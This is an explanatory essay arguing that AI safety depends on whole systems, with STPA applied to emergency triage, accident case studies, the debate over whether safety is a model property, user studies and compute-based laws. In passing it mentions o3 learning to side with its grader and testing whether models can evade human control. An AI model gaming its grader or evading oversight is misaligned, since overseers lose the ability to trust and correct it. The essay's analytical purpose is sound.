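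In Leveson and Thomas's scheme, "the assistant gives a wrong answer" is a possible cause of this hazard, not a hazard itself. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts STPA to machine learning, however, gives faulty information from the software as an example of a hazard. That hazard would be too narrow for the emergency department, because a patient can wait too long even when every suggestion from the assistant is right.

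Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that no patient may wait longer than their condition allows. Another constraint requires the staff to notice and act if a patient does wait too long.

The analysts next draw the control structure, which shows who has authority over whom and what information comes back:

| Controller | What it decides | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether hospitals may use the assistant, and on what terms | Reports of injuries and near misses |
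| Hospital management | Staffing, procedures and which software to buy | Waiting times, nurses' corrections, what later happened to patients |
| Triage nurse | Each patient's place in the queue | The patient's appearance and measurements, the assistant's suggestion |
| Assistant | The urgency level to suggest | Symptoms, measurements, medical records |

Just drawing the structure can expose a flaw. If the queue changes automatically unless the nurse objects, the assistant controls the queue whenever the nurse is busy, even though the nurse formally has authority over the assistant.

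The third step takes each decision and asks how it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways, and maintain that there are no others:

| How a decision is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody makes it | The nurse does not move a patient up the queue when the patient shows signs of a stroke |
| Somebody makes it in the wrong circumstances | The assistant suggests "can wait" for a patient who is having a heart attack |
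| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant suggests a level before anyone has measured the patient's blood pressure |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The nurse leaves a patient at a low level for two hours while the patient gets worse |

Each entry states the patient's real condition, not what the nurse believes it to be. The analysts consider beliefs in the last step, when they ask why a competent person or a working program might make the unsafe decision.

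Suppose 30 patients arrive each hour and the one nurse on duty needs three minutes to check each of them properly. The nurse can check only 20, so the other 10 join the queue on the assistant's suggestion alone. Managers see that nobody is waiting at the desk and conclude that the assistant works well. The nurse never hears which patients later collapsed, so has no reason to distrust the assistant. The developer might also update the model overnight and change how it handles children's fevers, while the nurse still relies on experience with the old version. Even when the nurse correctly marks a patient as urgent, the doctors may not see it because their screen hasn't refreshed.

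These scenarios lead to more specific constraints:

- The assistant must not suggest a level until it has the patient's measurements.
- The queue must not change until the nurse confirms the suggestion.
- Management must call in another nurse when more than 20 patients arrive in an hour.
- Nurses must reassess waiting patients every 30 minutes, and must learn how earlier patients fared.
- The developer must announce updates, and the hospital must try each one on past cases first.
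- The regulator must collect reports of near misses as well as deaths.

A more accurate model would make some of these less urgent, but it would not replace any of them, and it might even lead the nurse to check less.

Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed STPA, so the claim needs independent confirmation. STPA considers the worst case and doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is, so it gives a hospital little help in choosing between a second nurse and a better screen when it can't afford both.

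### Crashes, a cancer adviser and benefit fraud

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorted accidents by where the technical design of a learning system had gone wrong. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the original paper's problems with real events.

For safe exploration they chose self-driving cars, which learn on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her, and the test driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how their drivers behaved, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that "they rarely did so".

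Dobbe reports in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the board named the driver's role as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight as contributing causes, and traced those to the company's culture. Raji and Dobbe overstate this finding when they write that the board declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause.

In a 2016 crash in Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognize a truck crossing the highway, and its driver died. The driver could have taken control at any moment, a property AI researchers call safe interruptibility. But the NTSB found that Tesla's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods, so the ability to interrupt was of little use.

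The example for scalable oversight is a cancer advice system that IBM built with the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. In 2018 US regulators approved a new cancer drug on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change the software's predictions. When the Houston project closed, no doctor had trusted the tool enough to use it on real patients. The doctors' caution seems to have worked as a safeguard.

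Raji and Dobbe used the Netflix Prize as their example of side effects. This contest to improve film recommendations led to a lawsuit over customers' private records. Netflix wanted better recommendations, but its customers were the ones who lost privacy. A definition of accidents based on the designer's intentions works poorly in such a case, because the designer may know about the harm and accept it.

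These cases show that causes outside the model can be decisive, but not how common such causes are, because Raji and Dobbe picked a handful of events to illustrate their point. Work on models is still useful. If Uber's software had recognized the woman in time, she would probably have lived, whatever the driver was doing.

Dobbe's 2022 chapter applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI more generally. One of its examples is from the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many fell into debt and had to sell their homes. The Dutch data protection agency concluded that officials had used a risk classification system. Dobbe writes that a controller needs a goal that includes safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and a model of the process. The Dutch officials could act, but the system used illegitimate inputs,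 had no safeguards, and didn't account for how an accusation affects a family.

Accuracy alone could not have solved this problem. If a system wrongly flags 1% of 500,000 honest families, officials who trust it will accuse 5,000 of them. The damage then depends on whether those families can appeal before they have to repay the money.

Dobbe also blames what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. The strength of steel limits what an engineer can build, but programmers can keep adding functions until nobody understands what the software should do, or should never do. Leveson traces nearly all serious software accidents of the preceding twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Dobbe considers large language models an extreme case of the curse.

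### Lessons from older disasters

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the latest major statement of this view in *Unsafe at any AUC*. The title plays on *Unsafe at any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry for blaming crashes on reckless drivers, and the paper makes a similar complaint about the AI industry. AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's performance. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random case of the kind it is looking for than to a random case of another kind. A perfect model has an AUC of 1.

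Their best example of its limits is a program that American health providers used to find patients who needed extra care. The program predicted each patient's medical costs and treated these as a measure of illness. Black patients spend far less than white patients with equivalent conditions, because of inequalities in American society, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. It would have done so even if it had identified high-cost patients perfectly, with an AUC of 1. The developers had worried about bias but hadn't seen that choosing costs as the target concealed it.

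Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Organisations misjudge risks, reward the wrong things, rush, and suppress bad news. They also assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and they push responsibility down to whoever is nearest the accident. Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, changed the assumptions in its risk model after a stress test showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt it. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

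Boeing's work on the 737 MAX closely parallels a developer's reuse of an AI model. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem for the airliner had already worked well in a military tanker. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing didn't explain to pilots, and a series of fatal crashes followed.

If a chatbot recommends a medicine that a patient must not take, the hospital may blame the triage nurse who failed to catch it. Kroll and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person, who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision. The Uber test driver, for example, faced a charge of negligent homicide. People who only watch a machine tend to become complacent and lose track of what it is doing, so a human backup is generally a weak safeguard unless the job gives that person time, information and something to do.

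The argument is weakened because all its evidence comes from disasters. Many companies rush and dislike bad news without having an accident, and researchers would have to study them too to find out how much these habits raise the risk. The cases are better evidence that technical success doesn't protect an organisation from the effects of its own habits.

Kroll and colleagues also warn against easy remedies. A company can't simply install a safety culture, and in experiments, appointed devil's advocates have little effect when everybody knows that the dissent is for show. Engineers at NASA's contractor were free to object and repeatedly warned against launching *Challenger* in the cold, but they had no power to stop the launch.

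### A component with no fixed use

Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, drew a more radical conclusion after attending a workshop on Leveson's methods at MIT. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, he wrote, "Systems can be safe or unsafe. Components cannot." A hard disk, for example, is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. A system that stores a hospital's records only on that disk is unsafe, but the same disk can be part of a safe system if other disks in distant cities hold copies. Likewise, a model that can output only "hot dog" or "not hot dog" is harmless however intelligent it is, but the same model would be dangerous if it recommended diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor.

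The examples show convincingly that context matters, but the rule is too strict. Engineers do call components intrinsically safe, and they name the gas and the faults that the claim covers. It makes sense to qualify a claim about a model in the same way, for example by saying that it doesn't reveal how to make nerve gas under a given set of attacks. Dobbe doesn't keep to Snover's rule either. AlgoSoc's opinion piece *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) quotes Dobbe calling a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron because such models are "unsafe-by-design". If components can't be called safe, the same reasoning would seem to rule out calling them unsafe.

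Snover admits that the first step of the alternative is the hardest. Disks come with specified error rates that engineers can design around, but AI models have no comparable specifications.

The more serious problem for system safety is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use to analyse. The triage example worked because the hospital, the nurse and the task were all known. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the analysis of a system in a known setting "downstream" safety. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on how hard it can press against frail residents. In a factory, the most important control on the same robot may be a way for maintenance workers to switch off its autonomy before they start work on it. Developers of general-purpose models mostly do "upstream" safety, testing whether a model could help someone make a biological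 weapon or could itself evade human control, without reference to any particular application.

Downstream engineers have found it difficult to analyse parts without knowing how they will be used. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor for cars. One manufacturer might fit a motor to every wheel, another a single motor on the rear axle, and each arrangement can fail in different ways. Analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

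McDermid and colleagues respond by proposing that upstream testers identify general kinds of failure and downstream engineers work out what each could do in their own setting. For example, if testers found that a driving model gets worse when conditions differ from its training, engineers who wanted to move it from France to Germany would compare the two countries' road signs, including their size, which affects how far away a car can detect them. A safety argument could have separate modules for the general model, the version adapted to a purpose, and the whole system. They present this as a research programme, and nobody has shown that the general findings are specific enough to be useful downstream.

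Another reply is that analysts can examine a class of uses. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help with safety analysis. The controllers include the language model, a layer of automatic checks and an engineer on call. The hazards it found include a report emailed with unresolved errors and a tampered description that steers the whole analysis. Finding them did not require a list of every machine, such as an aircraft or infusion pump, that the tools might analyse. However, these tools all serve one purpose, unlike a general chatbot. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to frontier AI, also at the level of the system around the model.

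Dobbe accepts that the flexibility of AI makes the method hard to apply, but concludes that a hospital shouldn't use a system if nobody can say what it must never do there. This is a good answer for hospitals, which can decline to use the system, but it doesn't help a person at home who asks a chatbot whether a chest pain can wait until morning. That control structure has no nurse or manager, only the user and the developer, so any constraints the developer wants to enforce have to be in the model or the software around it. An analysis of the whole system can therefore lead back to the model, because sometimes there is little else to control.

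### Safety cases and the people responsible for them

A developer's own uses of its models do form one fixed set that it can analyse. It trains the models, lets its staff use them and decides when to release them. Companies in other dangerous industries justify such decisions with a safety case, the kind of structured argument that LawZero offers for its predictor. According to McDermid and colleagues, a safety case rests on evidence and covers a specific application in a defined environment. The company often presents it to a regulator, who uses it to decide whether to grant approval.

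A safety case for the triage assistant might claim that patients won't wait dangerously long. Narrower claims would support this, for example that nurses catch most wrong suggestions, with records of their corrections as evidence. If the records come from quiet afternoons, a critic can point out that they are weak evidence of what happens on busy Saturday nights. According to Kroll and colleagues, an assurance case, a broader term for such an argument, can also state who makes each claim, who challenges it and who settles the dispute. Stating these roles makes it harder to blame only the nurse after an accident.

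In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. At the time, the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and ended on 1 October.

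Seven weeks later, on 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Frontier training takes place without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output during training within 35 seconds of a halt order.

This fits Leveson's account. A model that never leaves the laboratory can still cause harm there, so each move is a decision somebody can get wrong. The halt order also depends on good feedback. If the staff take half an hour to notice a problem, the model keeps running for 30 minutes and 35 seconds, and a faster switch would make almost no difference.

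The arrangement requires particular people at OpenAI to justify going ahead, when otherwise others might have had to prove a danger. But OpenAI imposed the rule on itself and can relax it. McDermid and colleagues note that in most industries the developers do much of the analysis and independent reviewers scrutinize it, with more independence where the possible harm is greater. They also see merit in having critics write an opposing "risk case", so that a regulator can read both cases. Unless somebody outside the company can stop it from going ahead, a reviewer who objects may be overruled, as the *Challenger* engineers were.

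### The strike on a school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Maven, a military targeting system with AI from Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026).

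If these reports are right, the strike resembles the accidents Leveson describes. With old intelligence, the attackers' picture of the site would no longer have matched the site itself. An ignored warning is feedback that someone received but did not act on. Speed would have made both problems more dangerous. If one person needs 30 minutes to check a target properly, a thousand targets take 500 hours of work, which would require about 21 qualified people checking continuously for the 24 hours. It is not public whether the military had that many people or expected that much checking.

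Palantir disputes part of this account, saying there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). That could be true even if the press reports are accurate, because software can process old information exactly as designed. AI may also have made no difference, since out-of-date intelligence can mislead planners who work with paper maps. The known facts don't fully support a headline about a war "betrayed by AI".

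Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, and did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A human's presence alone gives little assurance of safety. Uber's car also had a human in it, and safety depended on whether that person was paying attention and whether anyone at Uber checked. Amodei's uncertainty suggests a gap in the control structure. Military secrecy may explain the gap, but a developer that can't find out how a customer used its model still can't learn from the result.

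The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public record doesn't establish what Maven showed its users about the school, how old that information was, who received the warnings, or how long anyone spent checking the target before approving the strike.

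## The dispute over whether safety is a property of the model

Snover's rule was that only systems, not components, can be safe or unsafe. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in *AI safety is not a model property*. They are mainly concerned with misuse, in which a model does what a user asks and the user does harm with the result. They argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to tell a harmful request from a harmless one, so work on the model alone cannot solve the problem.

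### The phishing email

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to write persuasive ones tailored to a particular person. Such an email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the reader to open the attached file. Nothing in the text is malicious, because the harmful code is in the attachment, which the fraudster has no reason to show the model.

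The general argument has four steps:

1. Whether an output is harmful depends on its context. The same email is harmless when a real project manager attaches a real schedule.
2. The model cannot see that context. It receives only the request, and the user decides what to put in it.
3. Without the context, the model cannot refuse the harmful requests and answer the rest. The only sure way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails.
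4. Developers therefore cannot leave decisions about misuse to the model, and most defences have to be somewhere else.

Suppose a model receives a million requests for emails of this kind, and 1,000 of them come from fraudsters. If fraudsters and honest users word their requests identically, a filter that refuses half of all requests will stop 500 fraudulent emails and 499,500 honest ones. Even if some phrase is 20 times as common in fraudulent requests, the odds that a request containing it is fraudulent rise only from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 2%.

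Disinformation works in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading social media posts had about 50 times the effect of false ones. A propagandist could have a model that never writes falsehoods summarize a true news story, then add the misleading context afterwards. A model also can't tell whether a question is somebody's homework.

They say the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking than to misuse. They also allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children and memorized copyrighted text, which are a problem regardless of how they are used.

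The second step is the most vulnerable, because how much context a model has depends on how people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves imagine an automated attack that searches a victim's social media profiles, writes the email, takes over the account, copies the data and hides the traces. An agent that did all this would have most of the context that a model asked only to write the email lacks. A careful criminal could split the job among several models so that none of them receives the whole plan, but that takes more skill and time.

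### Defences outside the model

Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's four recommendations concern red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do.

- *Put most defences against misuse outside the model.* Email scanners and lists of malicious websites catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.
- *Assess marginal risk*, meaning the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. In 2024 they and their collaborators judged that openly downloadable models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws but a substantial risk of fake intimate images. Judgements like these go out of date as models improve.
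- *Use red teaming as an early warning.* Somebody can always misuse a model, so testers should find out what attackers have newly become able to do, and defenders can then prepare.
- *Let third parties lead the red teaming.* A developer that catches its model giving out dangerous information can correct the model and avoid bad press. If it builds the best hacking tool it can and the tool works, it has no such remedy and must admit to releasing a dangerous product, so it has a reason not to look.

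"Outside the model" does not have to mean outside the company. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can review everything an account has asked for, which gives it far more evidence than a single request. If an account sends three requests that each contain a phrase 20 times as common among fraudsters, and the three clues are independent, the odds of fraud rise from 1:999 to

$$20^3:999 \;=\; 8{,}000:999,$$

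or about 89%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such reviews are much easier than building good judgement into the model. In 2024 they complained that developers published too little for anyone to know how well the reviews worked.

Defences outside the model take other people's time and money. For example, since any video may now be fake, viewers need some other way to decide whether to believe what they see. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers should bear part of this burden, because they profit from the beneficial uses, but that the law has no way to make them do so. They suspect that people believe in safe models partly because the belief is convenient. A company could test its model, release it, and accept liability only if its guarantee of safety failed. But the opposite belief can also be convenient, because it lets a developer leave the work to email providers and schools.

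### Laptops and aircraft

In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2025) rejects the term "AI safety", which he thinks makes as little sense as "laptop safety". He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and, like a laptop, is neither safe nor unsafe, because everything depends on what people do with it. He prefers "responsible AI", which puts the duty on the people who build and use applications.

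Ng grants that some things are unsafe because of how they were built, such as an aircraft that is likely to have a mishap even with a skilled and attentive pilot. His argument therefore depends on AI being more like a laptop than an aircraft, but AI resembles both. A fraudster who uses an email written by a model is like a criminal who uses a laptop. But OpenAI's o3 learned to side with its grader because of its training, without any user asking it to. Ng counts unsafe medical diagnoses among the harmful applications, but a model that gives a careful doctor a wrong diagnosis is more like the aircraft.

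Even laptops are an imperfect example. Manufacturers have recalled some because their batteries could catch fire, a defect that no advice about responsible use would have fixed.

### When a measure belongs in the model

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense in the model, while others belong in the surrounding system or the deployment context. He thinks choosing the right place takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out one or another don't help.

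The two essays partly address different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone can tell how safe a model is without specifying a context, while O'Keefe asks where to put a safety measure. A safety measure can belong in the model even if the model's safety depends on context, just as engineers put brakes in a car even though its safety also depends on the road and the driver.

A simple rule shows when refusing a request makes sense even though the model can't tell who is asking. Let $p$ be the share of requests from people who would do harm, $H$ the harm that results from answering one of them, and $B$ the benefit of answering an honest one. Refusing everybody is better than answering everybody if

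$$pH>(1-p)B.$$

Suppose that one in 1,000 requests for the email is fraudulent, that each fraudulent email costs its victims $1,000 on average, and that each honest one saves the user $5 worth of time. The expected harm per request is then $1 and the expected benefit is almost $5, so the model should write the emails.

Suppose instead that people ask for complete instructions for making a virus that could start a pandemic. If only one in a million of them would use the instructions, and the damage would be $1 trillion, the expected damage is $1 million per request. Answering would be worthwhile only if each honest request were worth about that much. The model has as little information about the person asking as it did with the email, but it no longer has to pick out the malicious users, because the benefit lost by refusing everyone is small in comparison.

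In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting O'Keefe's position by applying it to one case. They had at first listed intimate images made without a person's consent among their exceptions, then noticed that a model cannot determine whether the person consented, so it can only refuse all intimate images. Many developers have their models do this, and they call it a worthwhile trade-off, unlike refusing to write any emails.

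They do resist it for biological weapons, with two arguments. The first is that the information is already on the internet, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. That judgement was about the models of early 2024, and it weakens as models get better at helping with laboratory work. The second argument is more durable. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask concern ordinary biology, so a model that never helped one would have to refuse all bioengineering. In terms of the rule, a broader refusal turns away more valuable honest work for each dangerous request it stops.

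The model is therefore well suited to blocking a complete and dangerous recipe that hardly anyone needs, but not the recipe's separate ingredients. A company that makes DNA to order can check what a customer wants to produce, which the model often can't. Developers could also leave the most dangerous texts out of the training data. This measure comes closest to Kletz's "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", and it would still protect people if someone downloaded the model and removed its tendency to refuse. But a capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains, so developers would have to test whether it can.

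### Three layers of evaluation

If safety depends partly on context, testers have to examine more than the model. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed three layers of evaluation. "Sociotechnical" means concerning technology together with the people and institutions that make and use it. The team, from Google DeepMind, took the idea from system safety and used misinformation as its example. For a chatbot that answers questions about vaccines, the layers might look like this:

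| Layer | What evaluators examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The AI system and its parts, including training data and filters | How often does the chatbot make a false claim? |
| Human interaction | What happens when people use it | Do users believe the false claims, and does a warning label help? |
| Systemic impact | Effects on society, the economy and the environment | Do people lose trust in doctors and newspapers once millions use it? |

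Results can differ from one layer to the next. If a chatbot is wrong in 5% of its answers and users believe one error in ten, it misleads them in 0.5% of cases. If a second chatbot is wrong in 1% of its answers but users believe nine errors in ten, it misleads them in 0.9% of cases. The second chatbot does more harm, but it would rank higher on a test of capability alone.

In Weidinger and colleagues' framework, evaluators can work on all three layers at once and use a finding in one to decide what to look for in another. For example, if a chatbot works badly for speakers of one language, they may later bear more of the harm. Effects that appear only across a whole population are the hardest to measure, because so much else in a society changes at the same time.

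The team then collected every safety evaluation of generative AI it knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most tested capability, and few tested human interaction or systemic impact. Three quarters examined only text, four evaluations examined audio, and none examined video. There were large gaps even in well-covered subjects. Of 83 evaluations of how AI represents social groups, 17% examined links between occupations and two genders, and few dealt with age, religion or disability. The survey is three years old and may be incomplete, but it explains why a developer in 2023 could publish extensive safety results without having observed people using the product.

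### The same answer for different users

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much the user matters. They used Reddit posts seeking advice about health or money to produce general questions that anybody might ask, six for each of eight themes, such as managing debt. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions.

People with professional experience in health care or financial advice invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems at once, such as debt, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer's safety from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without any information about the user and again with a user's profile.

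Without a user profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with low vulnerability, the score was 5 or 6, so the rating without a profile had been slightly too low. For the middle group, the score fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones. The pattern held for all three models.

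Advice to pay off a credit card as quickly as possible may suit someone with savings but could leave someone else without money for medicine.

Users can tell a chatbot about themselves, so the team added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. One version used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice, and the other used the facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists overlapped almost completely for health. With the added facts, the scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but stayed a point below the rating given without considering the user.

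This supports the first step of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, that the same output can be safe for one person and unsafe for another. It also counts somewhat against the second step, because the models gave better answers when they had more context. Developers can train a model to ask about savings and illnesses before giving advice, which might improve its answers further.

The numbers deserve little weight. No human experts checked o3's ratings, and a judge that has just read about debt and illness might rate any advice as more dangerous, whether or not it is. The experiment also used single questions, while real users can reply. Kempermann and colleagues measured how dangerous an AI judged the advice to be, but nobody acted on it, so the results don't show how often people come to harm.

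### People who ask a chatbot about symptoms

A study led from Oxford tested the models with human users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave each of them up to two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right response for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

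The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group used the language model GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. The fourth could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and then to language models instructed to act as patients and consult another model.

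| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a model chose a response as well as those with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of correctly naming a condition. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the illness was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

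Information got lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important symptoms. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of cases, compared with 94.9% when they had the whole scenario. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, users often failed to choose it. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, only about a third of them correct, and people without medical training had little basis for deciding between them.

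Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice users received. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Standard tests would not have revealed these problems or given a hospital much idea of how its patients would fare. The models usually passed medical exam questions on the same conditions, but in several cases they scored above 80% on those questions while users succeeded less than 20% of the time. The simulated patients did better than the real ones and had difficulty with different scenarios.

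The participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or panic. The study also ran from August to October 2024, and current models are far more capable. The results therefore do not show how well people would do with today's chatbots, but they do show that a model's score alone can be a poor guide to what its users will achieve. Bean and colleagues doubt that better exam results alone would close the gap between the two.

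Developers may still be able to reduce the problem by changing the model. Doctors ask questions because they know that patients leave things out, and a chatbot that asked the right questions and gave one clear recommendation might avoid much of the trouble. If so, part of the solution is in the model, which supports O'Keefe on where to fix problems. The failure appeared only when people used the models, however, so the result also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of where to look for problems.

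### Radiologists working with AI

Breast screening in Sweden worked better when radiologists used AI. Two radiologists normally examine each mammogram (breast X-ray). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either this procedure or one with AI. The AI gave each image a risk score and marked suspicious spots. Low-risk images then went to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

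The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening would miss more cancers. The researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. Under the trial's plan, AI would pass if the researchers could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than the other group's. The rate was 12% lower (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher), so AI passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) attributes the 12% difference to AI, but a difference of this size could easily be chance.

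Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with no more false alarms. The difference in detection was statistically significant, but its benefit is less certain. ecancer reports that screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers may be ones that the ordinary procedure would have caught at a later screening, and earlier treatment could help those women. Others may be tumours that would never have caused trouble, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The trial cannot distinguish between the two. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the trial did not measure unnecessary diagnoses or deaths from breast cancer.

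Even so, this trial is much stronger evidence of safety than a test of the model would be. It compared the use of AI with the procedure it would replace, in real patients, and measured an outcome that mattered to them. The result covers one AI system, one type of mammography machine, and fairly experienced radiologists in Sweden, which makes it as specific as an engineer's claim about intrinsically safe wiring. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it doesn't support doing without radiologists.

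Doctors and AI do not necessarily make a good team. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors reasoned through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. How doctors and AI divide the work may matter as much as the quality of the model. When AI marks a spot on an image, the radiologist has a narrow question to answer, whereas a doctor who receives a whole diagnosis has to decide how far to trust it.

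Routine use of AI may also make doctors worse at working without it. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors found growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 22.4% after they had begun using it routinely. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI did cause it, a hospital whose AI system failed would find growths less often than one that had never used AI.

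### Laws that count training compute

Lawmakers have to attach duties to something they can identify, and several have chosen the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations and puts additional duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

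By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with 300 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about

$$6\times(3\times10^{11})\times(2\times10^{13})=3.6\times10^{25}$$

operations. It would come under the EU's rules for systemic risk but not under SB 53. With a trillion parameters it would need $1.2\times10^{26}$ and come under both.

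Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that policymakers seemed to have settled on $10^{26}$ operations as a threshold "rather arbitrarily". The threshold measures the computation used in training, not what the model can do or who uses it, so it is the same for a model that recommends films as for one that recommends drug doses. A small model trained on dangerous material could also fall below it. The EU partly allows for this because the European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as posing systemic risk, and can consider how many people use the model.

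The threshold makes more sense as a way of deciding which developers have to look for danger. Compute is easy to count before release, when nobody yet knows what people will do with the model. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and that it protects whistleblowers. No California law sets a standard of safety that a model must meet before release. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to certify a model as safe, so it can be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can do so. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports for the most powerful models.

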